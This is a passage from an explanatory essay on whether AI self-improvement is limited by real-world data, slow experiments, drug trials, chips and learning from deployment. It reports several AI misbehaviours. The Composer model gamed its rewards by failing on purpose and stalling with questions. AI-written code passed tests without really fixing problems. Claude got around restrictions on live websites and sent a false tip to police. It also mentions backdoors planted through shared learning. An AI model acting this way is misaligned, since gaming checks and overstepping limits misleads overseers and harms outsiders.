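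Lee and colleagues (2026), as the LessWrong essay reports, found that some learning carries over between very different kinds of data. Before training a language model on ordinary text, they trained it to continue grid patterns that each followed a hidden rule and contained no words or facts. The model then learned language about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch, and 160 million tokens of patterns helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The model had apparently become better at inferring a rule from examples, the kind of general ability that Davidson's argument depends on. But a 1.6-fold speed-up is tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

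Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than better learning methods, may account for most of what researchers have measured as improvement in software. Davidson accepts that this is plausible and that, if true, forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive.

### From simulation to the road

Self-driving cars are robots that have practised extensively in simulation. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and the company has trained its software on billions more in simulation. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that self-driving followed a path like AlphaZero's but took decades rather than hours, because safety limited how quickly each version could learn.

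The LessWrong essay attributes much of this need for data to the limited memory of the car's computer. A widely used version of Tesla's has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while the human brain has around 150 trillion neural connections. A small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same standard, so a car that could run a much larger network might need far fewer miles of driving data.

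Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author conceded that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving.

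Experience with self-driving cars suggests that simulation extends real-world data more than it replaces it. Tesla builds its simulator from videos recorded by its customers' cars, and the simulator can produce many variations on those situations. AI systems that train their own successors could do the same in any field where someone has already collected a good sample of what happens. They would do much worse in fields where the sample is missing the rare and important events.

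### What an automatic check misses

Programming ought to be one of the easiest kinds of work to check by computer. Yet METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written SWE-bench changes that passed the tests. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev reports that the rejection rate ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

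The maintainers objected to more than style. Many of the rejected changes did not fix the underlying problem, The Decoder notes, and some broke other parts of the program. The researchers also had the maintainers review changes written by people, to allow for inconsistent judgements. On average, the share of AI-written changes that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. The summary adds that the acceptance rate may be rising more slowly than the test scores, though the evidence for this is weaker.

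METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on AI's ability. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that some tests check for the solution a project adopted, and so reject others that are just as good.

Reed cites the study as an example of what would happen to AI researchers cut off from the world. If they trained successors on such tests, they would reward faulty work about as often as good work, and the test scores would keep rising. The study also partly supports Davidson, because exposing the problem took only four people and a few hundred examples. A chain might need regular contact with the world to keep its checkers accurate, but much less than if it had to learn everything from practice there.

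### Who builds the practice environments?

To train a model on a new kind of work by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a practice environment, which consists of tasks, software in which the model can act, and a checker that scores the result. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says an engineer spends about a week on each one, targeting a single weakness noticed in a leading model. Reed asks whether anyone expects to reach superintelligence by fixing weaknesses one at a time in this way.

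AI companies are spending heavily to get the data they lack. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some estimates put data generation at around 20% of their compute. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples.

Spending more money doesn't immediately produce more experts, though. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. This requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". He warned that companies that try to go faster "just produce slop".

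AI could remove the shortage of engineers. A million environments at a week each would take five million working days. A company running the equivalent of 20 million researchers, roughly what Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, could do that work in a few hours. But speed doesn't help an AI that can't tell good work from bad in the relevant field. It would have to learn the difference from experts, records or results.

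The AI may not need to be an expert itself, however. Davidson notes that people already build environments around problems they can't solve but whose answers they can check. An AI could do the same to teach itself a field in steps, with each step preparing it to set harder problems. This should work well where results are easy to check, as in engineering calculations, but badly in fields such as diplomacy, where people may disagree for years about whether a decision was right.

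### An experiment that would decide

Davidson's plan for developing learning methods could also test who is right. AI researchers would improve a learning method using only programming and mathematics. They would then stop changing it and apply it to fields they hadn't used to develop it. Davidson suggests starting with other digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government IT systems. The last tasks should be real-world ones, such as running a small shop or negotiating with suppliers. For each task, the AI would get the same instruction and hours of practice as a human beginner, and it would be scored on the shop's profits or the suppliers' contracts.

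Every version of the method should start from the same trained model, so that any difference between versions comes from better learning, not extra knowledge. If later versions needed less practice to match the beginners at real tasks, Davidson would have the better case, and collecting the remaining data might take months. If they improved at digital tasks but still needed as much real practice as before, a chain of AI successors would have to learn each field only as fast as real-world practice allows, as Reed expects. A comment on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over, to find out whether missing examples, poor generalisation or an inability to learn on the job holds AI back.

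Byrnes's description of a learner driver would make a good first test. A general learning method, with no engineering specific to driving, would get years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. The test would cost little compared with a large training run, and human learners provide a clear standard. A system that passed would be hard to explain if Reed is right.

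## How fast can physical experiments go?

Even the learner driver in Byrnes's test has to spend 30 hours in a real car, and a faster computer wouldn't shorten that time. Most improvements to AI software don't need physical experiments, because developers can test new training methods entirely on computers. But a chain of successors would need them to get better chips, more skilful robots and more scientific ability. Nobody knows exactly how a new chip performs until a factory has made one. A robot's grip has to be tested on real objects. To become a better scientist, an AI has to learn, at least some of the time, whether its predictions about cells or materials were correct.

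An AI doesn't have to cure a disease to become capable of curing one, and it can learn a lot about designing experiments from the records of old ones. Slow experiments therefore limit what a superintelligence could discover more than they limit AI systems' ability to produce one by training their successors. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because they would still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

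### Rounds and the time each one takes

Experimental projects usually go in rounds. Researchers decide what to try, make it, test it, and use the results to decide what to try next. The length of a project is therefore

number of rounds × (time for thinking + time for making and testing)

Suppose a team needs 12 rounds to find a better battery material, and each round takes one week of thinking and four weeks of making and testing samples. Each change in the table adds to the ones above it.

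| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| AI does the thinking instantly | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| AI chooses better samples | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| The team tests four times as many samples side by side | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The first round already contains the answer | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Thinking instantly would shorten the project by only a fifth. The team would save far more time by thinking better, because it would wait for results fewer times. But the project would still take at least four weeks unless someone found a quicker way to make and test a sample.

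Testing more samples at once saves time, but the cost rises steeply. Suppose researchers want to find the temperature at which an alloy cracks, to the nearest degree, within a range of 1,000 degrees. If they test one sample at a time, each result halves the range, so they need ten rounds and 10 tests. If they test nine samples at once, at evenly spaced temperatures, each round narrows the range to a tenth, so they need three rounds and 27 tests. To finish in one round, they need 999 tests. In general, k rounds of m tests can distinguish (m + 1)^k possibilities.

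When many conditions interact, there are soon too many combinations to test, even with extra equipment. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, describes a planned laboratory called Genesis that would grow yeast in 1,000 tiny reactors at once. With about 20,000 strains and 10,000 chemical compounds to choose from, it would have about 200 million possible pairs. Testing them all at one batch a day would take more than 500 years, so even a laboratory this large would need to choose its experiments well.

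### Amodei's limits on intelligence

What would hold back millions of AI systems that were smarter than Nobel Prize winners and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as people? Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals don't grow faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
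- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of particle physicists who lack results from a collider.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and are often slow to change their habits.
- The laws of physics limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

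Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. AI might replace an animal experiment with one on cells in a dish, or help build a better collider.

For biology, he guesses that such AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers also tend to make several of these discoveries. Both facts suggest that progress in biology is limited more by a lack of insight than by a lack of experiments.

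His figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up just as much. If major discoveries account for half of all progress, and only they become ten times as frequent, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. The difference is that ten years has room for more successive rounds of experiments. If each round takes six months, ten years has room for 20 and one year has room for two. AI systems could run any number of projects in parallel in either case, but two rounds leave almost no chance to learn from mistakes.

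Some readers find him too cautious. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks, when AI would put more intellectual work into them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. This is a good reason not to treat today's experiment times as fixed. But it doesn't show how soon AI would find the shortcuts, and finding them may itself take several rounds of experiments.

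Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists, so nobody can test it yet. But laboratories have since put less capable systems in charge of experiments, and the results show which parts of a round of experiments have become faster.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to search for cheaper ways to make protein outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory completed six rounds in six months and tested 29,527 recipes. By the end, the test protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and each litre of the mixture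 produced 27% more of it.

Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, but a round took a month on average. The reaction time, which sets the minimum length of a round, was therefore only about 3% of the total. Running the samples, as many as 146 plates in a round, took some of the remaining time. Staff also had to prepare and load chemicals, buy ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and fix solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. If a laboratory could complete a round in two days, six rounds would take 12 days.

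GPT-5 wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Before the fourth round, the staff switched to a better DNA template and cell extract. They also gave the model internet access and a paper describing the best published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

*The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. That is closer to the largest savings in the battery example. Robots made the metal powders, and the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Scientists could also inspect and correct the AI's assumptions about which compositions would work. The 12-fold gain is uncertain because nobody ran the slower project for comparison.

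The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). But when a rack jams at night, the experiments stop until a student logs in and tries to fix it. In an early run, the laboratory made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days, according to *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later corrected the paper about the run. Faster experiments can also produce mistakes faster, and people may take much longer to find them.

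AI can also reduce the number of tests. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched for the reaction conditions that gave the highest yield. It measured the best condition on about its seventh attempt, whereas testing in random order would have taken 14.5 attempts on average. The study replayed stored measurements, which made the comparison exact but excluded the spills and breakages of real lab work. Random order is also an easy standard to beat, since a good chemist wouldn't choose at random.

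A more dramatic case comes from Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University, which grows semiconductors only a few atoms thick. 孙滔 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, reports that Wang's students expected to spend months adjusting the furnace. An AI then recommended settings based on published papers and the laboratory's own equipment, and the first attempt worked. If the students' estimate was right, the AI's advice eliminated nearly all the rounds of trial and error. But a single success could be partly luck, and people still did an important part of the work.

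Choosing good experiments also requires noticing when a theory or simulation is wrong, because an agent that trusts a faulty one wastes real experiments on the wrong questions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 482*, describes a test in which an AI agent has to work out how a material conducts heat. The agent gets the results of one heating experiment, designs four more, and can use a simulator that may leave out some of the physics. When the simulator was incomplete, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable answers at their default settings. They worked out where the simulator could be trusted and based their estimates on that.

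Other gains come from shortening one step in a round of experiments. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites AI models that interpret X-ray measurements of a material about 100 times as fast as the standard method. How much time this saves depends on how much of each round that step used to take.

Most of these projects had a clear target, such as lower cost or higher yield, and the review of automated laboratories found that this kind of optimisation is the laboratories' most common use. The gains don't have to shrink after the first round. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a laboratory that improved an enzyme for reading DNA in three rounds, reducing errors by 37% compared with a commercial version. The share of promising candidates rose from about 60% to 70% during the process. But Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries like CRISPR,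 which are much harder to define as goals than improving an enzyme.

### An AI-designed drug in human trials

The drug rentosertib shows how little a project may gain overall when AI speeds up only the beginning. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, but that with AI it needs 12 to 18 months on average to find a candidate worth developing, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules along the way. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped identify the protein it acts on and design the molecule. Insilico had a candidate after 18 months and completed the first human tests 30 months after starting, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

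Progress then slowed to what Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, called "the speed of traffic". In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took the largest single dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Both groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result needed confirmation. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company skipped the usual next stage, a larger Phase 2 trial, and went straight to Phase 3 in China. This removes a round of testing, but the company enters the most expensive stage with less evidence.

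Insilico announced the start of the Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient in September. The company's timetable, as given by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, ends with approval four years after that:

| Stage | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients for a year and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 |
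| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Waiting for approval | September 2030 | 6 |

The year that patients must take the drug accounts for only 12 of the trial's 48 months. Recruiting takes more than twice as long. If adding hospitals cut recruiting to six months, and the last two stages took a month each, the trial would take 21 months. That would save 27 months, more than the 18 that finding the drug instantly would have saved.

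A more effective drug would also speed up the trial, because detecting an average benefit twice as large, with the same variation between patients, takes only a quarter as many people. Insilico could then recruit 80 patients instead of 320, which would take six and a half months at the planned rate. Amodei similarly argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure their effects. But each patient in Insilico's trial would still have to take the drug for a year, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign that it worked.

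Better predictions could save even more time by avoiding failed trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to one in three, a company would need to test about three candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. Companies can test several candidates at once, so this would save money first. It would also save time when researchers need the results of one failed trial to design the next drug.

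### Robots and chips

Robot trials can go much faster than drug trials because many are short and can run at the same time. Suppose a robot needs 100,000 attempts to learn to pick up awkward objects, and each takes 30 seconds. One robot would need about 35 days of non-stop practice, but 100 robots could finish in a little over eight hours. People can also provide some of the practice. Clark describes Tactus, a Meta glove that records the position of the wearer's hand and the force at each fingertip, even when an object hides the fingers from a camera.

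General-purpose models can already operate some laboratory equipment. Wang's team connected one to a microscope to find samples, photograph them and pick out the best crystals. For skills like this, the pace of experiments depends mainly on how many machines a company owns and how often they break. Other skills take longer to test, however many robots there are. For example, a robot's roof repair may not be tested until the next storm.

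Chips take much longer. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, because machines build it up in dozens of layers, one on top of another. Suppose engineers first need 18 months to design it, and then two months to test the finished chip. If the test reveals a serious error, they have to correct the design and go through the factory and the tests again. The whole project takes

18 + 2 × (3 + 2) = 28 months.

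If AI designed the chip instantly, the project would take 10 months, or 5 if the AI also caught the error before production.

Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, AI software could double in quality nine times in about 17 months. A chip that took 28 months to develop would arrive 11 months after the ninth doubling, so better chips would contribute nothing to that acceleration unless their design was already under way. A chip that took 5 months would be ready soon after the first doubling. AI could therefore make new designs available much earlier, but producing the chips would still require a factory with spare capacity. Building a new factory takes years, and Ord estimated that designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology would take decades.

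### Which delays can intelligence or money shorten?

Delays caused by equipment are the easiest to shorten. In the protein experiment, more machines and better-organised supplies could have removed much of the month each round took. AI can also help design laboratories, schedule their work and predict breakdowns. But someone first has to build the equipment. *Must Go Faster* (Ball, 2026) quotes the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who said in 2023 that an automated laboratory takes years to build but is then "like a Ferrari". Shared laboratories spare many users from having to build their own. Clark describes a company, Petrichor, that lets AI models order biological experiments directly and promises results "as quickly as the biology allows".

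A government can decide to shorten a delay caused by rules, which better ideas or more money won't automatically do. Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and thinks two months would arguably have been enough. AI could prepare applications faster and help regulators check them. Some waiting periods exist for good reason, though. If regulators accepted a two-month trial for a drug that starts to damage the liver in the tenth month, the trial would miss the damage, and the first evidence would come from patients taking the drug after approval.

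Delays set by nature are the hardest to shorten, and people who disagree about AI's speed mostly agree on this. Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A more intelligent AI couldn't make people age faster, but it might find something else to measure. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing, such as a change in the blood that shows within months whether a treatment is working. Researchers would then need evidence that people whose marker improves live longer. For some candidate markers, they might get some of this evidence without waiting, because long-running health studies have stored blood from people whose later lives are on record. Those samples could show which markers predict a long life, but not whether using a drug to change a marker would make people live longer.

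## Could use by real people supply the missing experience?

Insilico needs years to recruit enough patients for its drug trial, but millions of people use popular AI systems every day. Each session can show whether the AI's work helped someone, which stored text and simulations often can't. If developers could quickly turn that evidence into better models, deployment would supply the practice data that Reed says don't yet exist, perhaps without slowing a chain of successors much.

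The simplest way to learn from deployment is to keep logs of what the AI was asked to do, what it did and what happened next. A developer can then train the next model on the sessions that ended well. Corrections contain more information, because a user who rewrites a paragraph supplies both a poor version and a better one, and the developer can train the model to prefer the second. Developers can also use reinforcement learning on live results, scoring the AI's work by users' reactions.

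### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains its Composer model on live results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that most of Composer's training happens in simulated programming environments. A simulator can imitate a computer well, but not the person giving it instructions. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described how it learns from real users instead:

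1. Cursor makes the current version of Composer available, and programmers give it work. They usually respond to an edit within an hour.
2. Cursor's software records the responses, and the company converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. An algorithm adjusts all the model's weights towards behaviour that earned high rewards.
4. The new version takes a set of standard tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
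5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. This speed also makes the training work better, because the model learns from its own recent behaviour rather than that of a much older version.

Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved model, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them.

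Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had misused a tool, so it learned to make these errors on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. But users only complain about faults they notice, and a security flaw could go unnoticed for months after the edit that introduced it had earned a reward.

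Five hours may also be close to the best case. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user. Feedback would then be rarer, though more informative because the user would judge a finished piece of work. An agent that worked alone for a month at a time would get about 12 such judgements a year.

Cursor credits its next model, Composer 2.5, to more training, harder practice environments and new learning methods. It built the model on the same base as Composer 2, so even with a very fast feedback loop, Cursor still relied heavily on practice inside its own computers. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* distinguishes between learning from experience and improving the process that produces improvements. Composer learned from experience, while Cursor's staff designed and repaired the process.

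### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think experience will become the main source of progress in AI. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. New theorems and technologies aren't in that data anyway. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

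"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents should learn over months or years from what their actions cause, rather than mainly from experts' opinions of those actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, while someone who eats it can report the result. If an agent's reward depends on the expert's opinion, the agent can't discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses.

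Different users want different results, so Silver and Sutton suggest training a second network to choose the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user is unhappy with the outcome, it changes the combination. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning. The agent could also learn to predict the effects of its advice and use those predictions to plan.

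AlphaProof is weak evidence for the slower parts of this plan, because a proof checker returns a result almost at once, while a fitness programme takes months. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations to open-ended real-world problems. They also say that the time needed to act and see the consequences "may provide a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. They agree with Reed that experience of the world matters, but they expect it to take AI well beyond human ability.

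### Patel's proposal to pool what copies learn

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI could become superintelligent by doing ordinary jobs. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, learn as they went, and combine what they had learned. The model could then gain experience of every occupation, which no person can do. Patel thinks this might lead to superintelligence quite quickly, even without further improvements to the model's algorithms.

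Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes one way AI could gain experience through use, which the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents would do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would learn from all of them in batches. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees about 200,000 in a 40-year career. Ten thousand copies of an AI doctor, each seeing 20 patients a day, would see that many in one day.

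Extra copies may teach the model less and less. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot and the next 1,000 to learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If learning grew with the square root of the number of copies, a thousand times as many copies would learn only about 32 times as much. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast replied that many jobs have a long tail of unusual cases, and that in AI research even the billionth copy might see something new. Large numbers of copies help most with rare cases. An agent that handles ten cases a day would wait 274 years on average for a one-in-a-million event, but a million such agents would together meet about ten a day.

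Patel's proposal would also put a company that kept a strong model secret at a disadvantage. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. If models learned mainly from customers, a company that waited that long would give its competitors' models four months of extra experience.

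### What learning on the job requires

Most current models don't retain what they learn in a session unless somebody writes it down. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once and leave notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument. The hundredth student can't play, no matter how good the notes are. Notes work better for facts, such as which clients dislike phone calls.

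Nathan Lambert at Interconnects is more optimistic about this approach. He argues that memory features and access to a user's work could give models most of the context Patel wants. That could work for jobs where the necessary knowledge fits into documents, but Patel gives an example where it may not. A biologist he met has to decide whether a dot on a microscope slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could easily train a model to do this, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training programme for every small task each worker does. The model would have to learn from a few remarks by a colleague, as a new employee does.

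Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that reinforcement learning could in principle work much like human learning on the job. He said current models are worse than people at reliably judging whether they have done something well and at learning a lot from each result. He considers both differences of degree, and expects developers to make up some of the gap with more compute and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects a gradual change in which developers add on-the-job data to a model weekly at first and later daily.

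Composer already gets updates more often than that, but they adjust one shared model to the average user and don't let it learn one laboratory's slides. Separate weights for each customer would do more, but would take much more compute to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it writes more than 2,400 responses at once, so serving one person with their own version could take over 100 times as much compute per response. Merging many customers' versions back into one model is even harder. In late 2025 Patel guessed that this kind of learning might take another five to ten years to reach the human level, and in August 2026 he was still describing it as something to come.

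### Why self-driving cars took so long

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect deployment to hold AI back for much longer. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI's largest effects will take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it each take time. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan writes that AI now "needs to learn by doing", which means slow adoption also slows invention.

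Self-driving cars are their main example. A developer can't send a car onto many roads until it is fairly safe, so each safer version lets the developer gather only a little more experience. Prospect reports that they also cite hospital systems that were built to predict conditions such as sepsis but often failed in real use.

Real-world use can expose problems that are hard to anticipate. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo's cars crowding into a car park at night and honking at each other incessantly. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation put out traffic signals across a third of the city. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Waymo's cars were designed to treat dead signals as four-way stops, but sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stopped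 in the road.

It takes a lot of driving to show that driving software is safe. Suppose a developer wants to show that new software causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate for human drivers. If the true rate were exactly one per 100 million, the chance of driving 300 million miles without a death would be e^−3, or about 5%, so the developer needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate the test would take 27 months, and strictly speaking each new version of the software would have to start again. With ten times as many cars, the test would take under three months.

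Developers can learn sooner from minor accidents. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's collisions in California, which include any contact however slight, fell from about 10 per million miles to 6 in a single quarter. But the cars needed remote help as often as before, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

Waymo's driverless service is growing quickly. It completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. It reached 14 cities that month (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October, its cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Within one week, it added nearly 250 square miles of territory (Fred Lambert, Electrek, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

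Safety still limits how quickly Waymo can expand. The company halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026. In Dallas, it served only people from a waiting list for six months before opening to everyone, and it had not yet tested driverless cars on freeways there (Waymo (2026), *From the road*). Gaining experience this way is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $372 million (Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

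Self-driving is most comparable to other kinds of AI where a mistake can injure someone or can't be undone, as in surgery or running a power grid. It is much less comparable to AI for programming, because a programmer can reject a bad edit in seconds. That is why Cursor can release a new version after five hours. Self-driving also took decades partly because neural networks and chips weren't good enough for many of those years, so the road testing alone didn't require that long.

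Better training methods might reduce the need for road data too. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) describes a program that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself in a simulator. It used only 30 minutes of recorded human driving, which discouraged habits that people would find strange. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip, and in that time the program practised for the equivalent of about 63 years, according to ThakiCloud. This supports Davidson's view that a little real data can help a lot. But the simulator's makers might not have thought to include a power cut that leaves the cars waiting for overworked staff.

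### What a million agents can't speed up

Large numbers of agents can overcome bad luck and noisy results. Suppose an AI advises companies on prices, and one pricing policy raises yearly profit by 1% on average. Other influences move a company's profit up or down by about 20% (the standard deviation), so a single company's result says almost nothing about the policy. If n companies follow the policy and n others don't, the random error in the difference between their averages is about

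20% × √(2/n)

The 1% effect is twice as large as this error when n is 3,200. Agents advising 6,400 companies could therefore discover in one year what a single company might not discover in thousands.

But they would still have to wait for the year to end, and ten rounds of revision would take ten years no matter how many companies took part. Likewise, if a treatment prevents strokes over the next decade, the ten thousand AI doctors would learn that no sooner than a human doctor would.

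The comparison also works only if the agents try different things, and copies of one model may give every company the same advice. If companies choose whether to follow it, those that do may already have been better managed, which could explain any better results. Assigning policies at random would solve both problems, but few companies would let an AI supplier set their prices at random, and doctors would need patients' consent to assign treatments that way.

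Pooled experience would therefore improve some skills much sooner than others. Models could learn quickly from customers' questions, program edits and short documents, but slowly from business strategy, education and long-term medical care. Successive models could use early signs of success, such as whether customers renew a contract, but they might then learn to produce those signs instead of the result itself, as Composer did with its clarifying questions.

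### Privacy and accidents

Developers also need permission to learn from people's work. A company's sessions with an AI may contain its trade secrets, and its rivals may use the same model. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

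Attackers could also exploit shared learning. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a model that learns from everyone. Developers could inspect each batch of lessons before adding it, but thorough inspection would lengthen the cycle. The subliminal learning experiments also suggest that harmless-looking data can carry unwanted traits.

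Live practice can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Developers can't train a successor to avoid such a mistake until they notice it. Simulated websites are safer, but they bring back the problem that led Cursor to use real customers.

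### Progress on paid freelance projects

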